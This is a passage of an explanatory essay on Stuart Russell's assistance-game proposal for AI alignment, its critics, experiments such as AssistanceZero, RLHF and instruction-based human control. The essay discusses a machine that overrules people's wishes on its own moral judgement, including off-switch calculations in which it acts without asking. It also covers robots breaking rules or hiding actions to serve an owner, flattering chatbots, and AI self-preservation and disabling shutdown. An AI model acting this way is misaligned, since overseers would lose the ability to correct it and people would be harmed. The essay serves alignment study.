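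Machines could instead be asked to serve people's interests, even when those differ from what people want. Otherwise, people might choose convenience every day until they could no longer look after themselves. In an interview, *The flaws that make today’s AI architecture unsafe*, Russell replies that the first principle already covers this, because people don't want to be enfeebled in the long run. That is probably true of most people now, but it protects them only as long as it stays true. The alternative is a machine that overrules people's considered wishes based on its own theory of what is good for them, and most people would find that more frightening than a machine that lets them be lazy.

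### Adding preferences up

Almost anything a powerful machine does will help some people more than others. Harsanyi proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an agent acting for a population must maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. One assumption is that the agent is indifferent between two outcomes whenever everyone in the population is. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, and Harsanyi needed a further argument to conclude that an impartial agent should make them equal.

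Giving people's preferences equal weight means little without a common scale for comparing them. Robbie can learn from Alice's choices that she would give up one lollipop to avoid one pinprick. She would make the same choice whether the two were worth +1 and −1 to her or +1,000 and −1,000, but the difference matters if Robbie must give one lollipop to one of two children. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" with feelings so intense that a machine adding up utilities would give it everything. Russell suspects that real people's scales don't differ by very large factors. He suggests comparing their brain responses, or asking how many extra minutes they would wait in an airport to avoid a pinprick. The second method assumes that a minute of waiting is about equally bad for everyone, which is itself a choice about how to compare people's preferences.

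Harsanyi also assumed that everyone starts with the same beliefs. In Russell's example, Alice wants to go to the cinema and expects rain, while Bob wants to go to the beach and expects sun. Suppose each is 90% sure, and getting the preferred outing is worth 10. If Robbie tosses a coin, each child expects 5. If it promises the cinema in case of rain and the beach in case of sun, each expects 9, so both prefer the promise. Russell and two colleagues proved in 2018 that a machine acting for people with different beliefs should likewise shift its weights towards those whose predictions come true. Over a lifetime, that could leave badly informed people with very little influence, even though they agreed to the arrangement.

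Maximizing total utility also has strange implications for population size. Two million people with 90 units of utility each have a total of 180 million, so they count as a better outcome than one million people with 100 units each, who total 100 million. Repeating this reasoning favors an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Russell has no solution, and wants one before people ask machines for climate policies that might affect how many people are born.

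The best defence is that governments already face these choices. Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* makes this point about conflicts between cultures, which require trade-offs whoever decides. Russell says there that when one person's religious beliefs call for killing another, the other's right to life trumps those beliefs "every time". Hardly anyone would disagree, but adding up preferences doesn't guarantee that result, since enough believers with strong enough preferences could outweigh one person's preference to live. To guarantee it, Russell would have to add a right that the sum cannot override.

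### Harriet, Robbie and the Somalia problem

Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that Robbie can't avoid these problems by serving only its owner, Harriet, and has to take other people's preferences into account. In his example, Harriet's anniversary dinner clashes with a meeting with a secretary-general, so Robbie delays the secretary-general's plane. Making Harriet legally liable would only give Robbie a reason to hide what it did. Even if it obeyed the law, Robbie would push into queues and walk past someone having a heart attack to keep Harriet's ice cream from melting.

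If Robbie counts everyone equally, however, it will leave Harriet hungry after a hard day to help people in Somalia, who need it more. Nobody would buy such a robot. Russell therefore allows Robbie some extra loyalty to Harriet, perhaps related to what she paid. He adds that society might compensate her for the help Robbie gives to others, and that robots could coordinate so that they don't all leave for Somalia at once.

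In *Russell's Human Compatible*, Robin Hanson points out that giving Harriet's preferences any extra weight could again lead Robbie to steal or jump queues for her. Keeping Robbie from leaving her to help strangers could require a very large weight. Suppose dinner is worth 1 unit to Harriet, and Robbie could instead do 1,000 units of good in Somalia. Robbie stays with Harriet only if it counts her more than 1,000 times as heavily as a stranger. With that weight, it would also take something worth 100 units to a neighbour to give Harriet 1 unit.

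Hanson is less worried about loyal robots than Russell is. He argues that if most people had one, the robots would watch for violations and coordinate to discourage them, so cheating would be no worse than it is with clever human servants. This might well prevent theft, but it would do less about behaviour that is unpleasant but legal, and it would not protect people who couldn't afford a robot. Human servants also tend to have scruples, which a purely loyal robot would lack.

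A comment under Hanson's review suggests a better solution, which is to treat harming people differently from failing to help them. Robbie could then ignore Somalia and still refuse to rob the neighbours, as people expect of a human employee. But somebody would have to define a baseline for measuring harm. Robbie would also be following a rule about what it may do to others, and no longer simply maximising a weighted sum of what they want.

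### Norms suited to a role

Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue for replacing preferences with such rules. They call the usual approach "preferentist", divide it into four theses, and reject all four. Carroll also worked with Russell on preferences that machines can change.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the assumption that people roughly maximise a utility function. Apart from the difficulty of inferring preferences, they argue that a ranking of options leaves out the reasons for it. They think people judge options by several concepts, such as honesty or beauty, then weigh these judgements against one another where they can before deciding. A machine that knew someone's reasons could predict her choices in new situations better than one that knew only what she chose. They add that a reward given step by step cannot easily represent the wish to keep a promise, because whether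 an action keeps a promise depends on what the person said earlier.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a machine can be rational without a complete ranking of its options, and so without maximising expected utility. The usual argument for maximising expected utility is that anyone with gaps in her preferences can be led into a loss. Suppose Alice is offered a library job with a $10 bonus. She can't rank it against a mining job, so she may swap one for the other. She can't rank the mining job against the library job without the bonus either, so she may swap again and end up $10 poorer. But she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. A machine could have clear preferences within each task and none between tasks, so it would have no reason to talk its user into setting easier tasks.

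This objection challenges Russell's diagnosis as well as his remedy. He expects a capable machine with a fixed objective to protect itself, but a machine with no preferences about anything outside its task would have little reason to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to engineer such preferences at scale, and that Russell's own method, uncertainty about the utility function, might prevent the same bad incentives.

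"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" accepts that serving one person means satisfying her preferences in narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people readily trade time against comfort. It rejects this view for an assistant that stays with someone for years, because her preferences will change and conflict. The paper also criticizes alignment researchers, including Russell, for treating preferences as concerned only with oneself. That is unfair to Russell, whose model of Alice and Bob is about how much they care for each other. The paper makes a stronger point about chatbots. When people rate how well an answer follows instructions, they are judging whether it is a good answer of its kind, so their ratings are little evidence of what would make their lives as a whole go better.

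Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want many AI systems, each following standards suited to its social role, rather than one machine aligned with humanity's combined preferences. Everyone with a stake in a system would negotiate and agree on its standards.

Agreed standards handle the case of Harriet and Robbie better than any choice of weights. The standards for a household assistant could let Robbie cook Harriet's dinner while others go hungry, and still forbid it to delay planes or ignore a heart attack. But agreed standards have gaps, and Russell objected to laws because a clever machine would find the gaps in them. Robbie would need to treat the standards as an incomplete guide to what people will accept, and ask when it wasn't sure. That is close to Russell's second principle, so a designer could reject preferences as the target and still make the machine uncertain.

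### Machines that reason about ends

Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, think a machine should judge for itself which ends are worth pursuing. The two philosophers accept Russell's criticism of the standard model, in which a machine reasons only about how to reach the ends people give it. They welcome his proposal that a machine also reason about what people's ends are, but object that it would help people achieve pointless or bad ends if that was what they wanted. They argue that a machine is not really intelligent unless it responds to good reasons for having one end and not another. They think this would also explain why the machine should be uncertain, a feature they find ad hoc in Russell's account.

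Russell's main reason for resisting this, given in his short article *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, is that people are entitled to pursue their own objectives but machines are "not entitled to pursue their own objectives". Wright and Sparks would not give machines full moral autonomy in Kant's sense, but a machine that decides which ends are good may still reject ours.

In the off-switch game, a machine that aims to do what is right, rather than what people prefer, will not always defer to them. Suppose it is 70% sure that it ought to shut down factory farms because the animals suffer. Doing so is worth +10 if it is right and −10 if it is wrong, so acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. It could instead ask a person first and do as she says. If it thinks she judges such questions correctly 90% of the time, asking is worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 10 =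 6, so it asks. If it thinks she is right only 60% of the time, asking is worth 3, so it acts without asking. When the gain from being right equals the loss from being wrong, the machine defers only to people it considers better moral judges than itself.

Russell's machine also bypasses people it considers unreliable, but it is trying to learn what they want, and most people know more about their own wants than anyone else does. A person's view of what is right is one piece of evidence among many, and a machine that had read about slavery might consider human moral judgment unreliable.

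Wright and Sparks are still right that somebody has to reason about ends, because Russell does so when he excludes sadistic preferences. A machine could help by pointing out that a plan is cruel or pointless and leaving the decision to people. This would keep most of the benefit of moral reasoning without giving the machine a reason to overrule anyone, if its developers could keep the reasoning separate from the power to act on it.

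### Aspirations and richer models of value

Recent critics have looked for something between obeying preferences and letting machines choose. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, a workshop paper, want developers to align AI to people's aspirations and not to their flaws. People say they want accurate and honest machines, but when they rate answers they reward flattery and confident errors. Kazeev and Phan therefore want AI systems to aim at competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. An assistant could write a persuasive sales pitch but could not invent a customer's testimonial or help arrange a bribe, even where bribery is normal.

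They have a good reason to make honesty a limit rather than one goal among several. Exaggerating how well a treatment works can make patients more likely to take it, so a machine judged only by results would learn to lie to people for their own good. They also criticise Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, arguing that if the people who negotiate a standard hold bad values, the negotiation may endorse those values.

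That criticism is fair, but Kazeev and Phan still rely partly on preferences. They let the user's goal determine what counts as a competent answer, and they justify their limits as what people want on reflection, which is close to what Russell means by a preference. Their argument is strongest against training on people's immediate ratings. Their limits also have the same weakness as LeCun's safeguards, because developers have to think of the right ones beforehand.

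In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose that machines represent what people care about with "thick" models, which record why something matters to someone and distinguish lasting values from fads and addictions. A simple ranking of preferences can show that a person puts her career before her relationships, but not whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure. An assistant with a thick model might realise that a user who asks about health wants energy and enjoyment, and wouldn't sacrifice them to live as long as possible. Economists already try to refine preferences by excluding choices that are uninformed or driven by addiction, but Edelman and colleagues point out that this relies on judgments about what is good for people that the preferences themselves don't supply.

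Russell could reply that a person's ranking of whole lives already reflects all her reasons. It does, but a machine will only ever observe a small part of that ranking, and knowing her reasons would help it infer the rest. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Designers would also have to decide what counts as a value, which is easy for love and addiction but much harder for ambition or religious obedience.

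Few researchers have tried to settle such questions. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. They drew their sample from papers that cite four well-known works on training AI assistants and learning from human feedback, so their finding probably overstates how much the field depends on preferences. Russell at least defines his term, and lists malicious preferences, status-seeking and comparisons between people among the problems he has not solved.

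## Can Russell's alternative be built, and has anything like it worked?

In his July 2024 talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell told a meeting of AI safety researchers that replacing ChatGPT with a machine that plays assistance games was "still some distance away". Some critics doubt that such machines will ever be practical, because exact solutions take too much computation, neural networks have no obvious place for uncertainty about an objective, and companies would have to give up methods that already make money.

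### How hard is the computation?

To play an assistance game perfectly, a machine has to plan for everything it might learn as well as everything that might happen. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a version in which a person with a private preference acts once and the assistant responds once. Suppose there are ten possible preferences and each player has ten possible actions. The person has 10^10 strategies, because she can choose any of ten actions for each preference. The assistant also has 10^10, because it can choose any of ten responses to each of her actions. Even with one move each, the players have 10^20 possible pairs of strategies.

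A good algorithm doesn't have to check them all. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms that let the two players earn, on average over many rounds, at least about 63% (1 − 1/*e*) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, an equation in complexity theory that most computer scientists think is false.

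A worst-case guarantee of 63% would be good enough for many household jobs. The assumptions are more of a problem, because the person has to follow an algorithm too, and the assistant sees a score after every round. The person's preferences can change, but not in response to the assistant's earlier actions, so the guarantee doesn't cover cases like Bob and the conspiracy videos.

Some games are much easier to solve. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class that a robot can solve exactly, because one action by the person is enough to reveal her goal. In the paper's example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and are building one of two shapes. If the person wants an L, the next block can go on top or at the side, but if she wants the other shape, it must go at the side.

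Suppose the robot starts out 75% sure that she wants the L, and she puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes she is ignoring it expects her to do this half the time if she wants the L and always if she wants the other shape. Its confidence in the other shape rises only to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40%, so it finishes the L, and she could not have prevented this with any move. A robot that assumes she is trying to inform it reasons that she would have put the block on top if she wanted an L, so it builds the right shape. Better reasoning about people also makes the robot easier to correct in this example, but few real goals are so easy to tell apart from a single move.

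### Where would the uncertainty go?

Yudkowsky's practical objection, which Scott Alexander set out in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, is that deep learning developers know how to reward a network for getting closer to a target but not how to write an idea into it. Yudkowsky gave the example of telling an AI to maximise staples if snow is purple and paperclips otherwise. A programmer can write that instruction in a line of code, but nobody knows how to make a trained network adopt it as a goal. Making a network uncertain about what people want would be no easier.

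Russell replied that this is true only of AI based on deep learning. Future systems might combine deep learning with methods that people can program, either because the combination works better or because developers want it for safety. He pointed out that AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, is partly an old-fashioned program that searches through possible moves.

Yudkowsky granted that developers can train such systems to pursue simple goals in artificial worlds. He doubted that this would still work for a general intelligence, especially one that builds other AIs. He also doubted that anyone could give such a system goals about things in the outside world. A programmer can reward it for making a webcam image appear to show paperclips, but doesn't know how to refer to the actual paperclips.

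### A building assistant in Minecraft

In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell, tested Russell's side of this argument by building an assistance game in a simplified version of Minecraft. A player builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The site has 1,100 positions, each either empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20. The player and the assistant both gain a point when either of them brings the building one block closer to the blueprint, and both lose a point for each step away from it.

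Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the assistant learned to do almost nothing. If an assistant is only 40% sure that a block is right, placing it earns an average reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so an assistant that can't yet guess the goal does best by doing nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly, but they warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the player from building so that it could do the work itself.

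Their own method separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It adds two kinds of prediction to AlphaZero and works as follows.

1. A neural network looks at everything both players have done and estimates how likely each kind of block is at each position in the finished house.
2. The network also predicts the player's next action.
3. A search program uses these predictions to simulate different sequences of moves, and picks the assistant's next move.
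4. After a batch of practice houses, training adjusts the network to predict the real blueprints and the player's actions more accurately, and to favour the moves that the search chose. The cycle then repeats.

The assistant also needs a simulated player to practise with. Programs trained only to maximise the score were poor substitutes for people, because they finished at least 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real players. Programs that only imitated people built too slowly. The best simulated player combined imitation with some planning and finished 44%. Laidlaw and colleagues fitted it to 18 recorded sessions with five people.

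They then compared their assistant with two others. One had learned to predict a player's next action, much as coding tools complete a programmer's line. The other had been trained further to imitate an expert human helper, which is the first stage of RLHF.

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Building actions by the simulated player |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts the player's actions | 2.3% | 240 |
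| Imitates an expert helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| Plays the assistance game | 26% | 179 |

Real people also preferred the assistance-game assistant to the imitator. Each participant built the same house five times, once for practice and then, in random order, alone and with each of three helpers. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the assistance-game assistant 3.1, the imitator 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game assistant than alone. Participants were impressed by how it responded to correction. After it built some walls too high, for example, the player broke one of the extra blocks and the assistant removed the rest.

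This result is good evidence that assistance games are not hopelessly intractable, and that a designer can combine deep learning with explicit uncertainty about a goal. It doesn't show that assistance games beat RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not run the full RLHF procedure. They explain that raters would have had to compare single actions, and that it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up.

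The task also leaves out most of what makes Russell's problem difficult. Training compared the network's guesses with the actual blueprint, but nobody has an equivalent record of what a person wants from life. A blueprint is also the kind of simple goal in a fully known world that Yudkowsky had already conceded. The player's taste in houses doesn't change during the game, and the house affects nobody else. The player has no switch for turning the assistant off, so the experiment couldn't test whether the assistant would disable one.

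### Language models that know when to ask

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how to train a language model in the same way. The moves would be chat messages, and the hidden goals would be descriptions of tasks. One language model would play the user, and another, which knows the task, would judge the result. The assistant would gain nothing by fooling the user unless it also fooled the judge. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a similar method, in which an assistant practises on requests with missing details, with a simulated user who has limited patience for questions.

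Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, leave the language model unchanged and use a separate program to handle uncertainty about what the user wants. When a user makes a vague request, the program has the model list several things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and asks one only if the expected improvement is worth the trouble to the user. Tan Zhi-Xuan, a co-author, also led the criticism of preferences as a target for AI.

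On a set of household planning tasks, the program satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences. A model specially trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When the user could easily correct a mistake afterwards, the program often chose to act first. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt in this way, and they generally asked fewer questions when given more time to reason.

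This partly answers Yudkowsky's objection, because the program keeps its uncertainty in a list that people can read. But the scores still come from a neural network that nobody fully understands, and the program looks only one question ahead because exact planning is intractable. The users were also simulated. The program left four in ten preferences unsatisfied, so it isn't ready to run a household, but it shows that the approach can work with existing language models.

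It also weakens the objection about cost. Robin Hanson thought it hugely expensive to ask the field to give up fixed objectives, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues needed no new training, only extra computing time to consult the model repeatedly before each reply. Replacing language models with something safer by design would cost far more, but Russell argued in his 2024 talk that the companies had chosen a technology whose safety nobody can vouch for with high confidence. He compared them to an aviation industry that bred ever larger birds to carry passengers, then lobbied to abolish the regulator's rules when it complained that the birds kept eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean. The analogy makes a good point about regulation, but Russell's argument would be stronger if he had a working alternative to language models.

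### Is RLHF a version of Russell's proposal?

Developers have already adopted part of his plan. When Russell began making his argument, they usually wrote a reward function by hand. With RLHF, they instead train one on people's choices between answers, and researchers at his centre did some of the early work on the method. Chatbots also behave much more like assistants than the autonomous goal-seekers he warned about.

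But RLHF usually reduces those choices to a single score for each answer. Suppose 73% of raters prefer a confident guess to a clarifying question. In the standard formula, the guess then scores about 1 point more, and training pushes the model towards guessing. The score doesn't show whether the other 27% made a mistake or wanted something different, and training doesn't reward the model for finding out. Raters also tend to judge one reply at a time, so they give a question no credit for the better answer it would have led to.

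Whether RLHF counts as adopting Russell's proposal depends on which of his principles one considers essential. It follows the third, since the machine learns from human behaviour, though mostly from ratings rather than from what people do elsewhere in their lives. It largely drops the second, uncertainty about the objective, because the model is trained as if the learned score were settled. It also changes the first, since approval of an answer is only a proxy for what the person wants. Russell told ERR Novaator that chatbots flatter people because developers train them to please, and that a system that was never quite certain of its objective could avoid this. RLHF therefore moves towards his proposal, but the machine he described would remain uncertain of its objective after training.

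### Control by instruction

Some developers try to maintain human control by telling the model to accept it. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, in THE Journal, describes a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that Microsoft published in September 2026. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training but planned to use a revised version from 2027.

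Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude similarly gives priority to not undermining human oversight, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning. Claude may object or refuse to take part, but it should not use lies or sabotage to avoid correction. Anthropic's reason, which is close to Russell's, is that training might have given Claude bad values without anyone noticing, including Claude. But the doubt that makes correction necessary is mainly the developer's, whereas Russell wanted the machine to be uncertain too.

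Control by instruction, like Nayebi's and Thornley's designs, has the clear advantage that the machine can keep accepting correction even when it has nothing left to learn. But developers have to train the instruction into a neural network, and Lindsey judged that such training often generalises poorly. A ranking in a document is also much less exact than Nayebi's weights. A model that has learned to put human control first still has to recognise when an action would weaken that control, and nobody can yet check that it will do so in an unfamiliar situation.

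### What Russell now says about language models

Russell does not think language models have made his warning obsolete. In his 2024 talk he said that they "are not optimizing a fixed objective", and that this made matters worse because they are likely to pick up human goals by imitation. His example was chatbots that try to persuade users to marry them, which is a normal goal for a person but "deviant" for a machine. In November 2026 he went further, saying that AI systems "have objectives of their own and we do not understand how they work", according to Hindustan Times' *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation instinct*.

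He has also doubted that language models will lead to human-level AI. On a podcast before the 2026 AI summit in India, he said that making them larger would not produce real intelligence, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people in every area, was several breakthroughs away. Hindustan Times published extracts in *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away*. He later told Sinha, in *75 per cent chance Artificial General Intelligence will not succeed*, that the current push for AGI had about a 75% chance of failing. He finds the remaining 25% frightening because he thinks people would lose a conflict with such a machine. By November he sounded less sure. Hindustan Times reported him as noting that most heads of AI companies expect AGI between 2027 and 2030, and that they see more of the latest models than he does.

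Russell would still prefer a different technology. He told ERR Novaator that training a neural network is like training an electrical circuit, although engineers stopped wiring circuits for each calculation once they had programming languages. Researchers train networks anyway because a small change usually breaks an ordinary program. He would like someone to invent a programming language whose programs can improve gradually, as networks do. Such programs might be easier to inspect, and a designer could write uncertainty into them directly, but nobody has built one that rivals a language model.

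In the meantime, he wants safeguards that don't depend on the machine's beliefs. He told ERR Novaator that AI agents need a cryptographic shutdown code that a misbehaving model could not crack, disable or delete when copying itself. This resembles the small, checkable shutdown module that Carey recommended more than it resembles the off-switch game.
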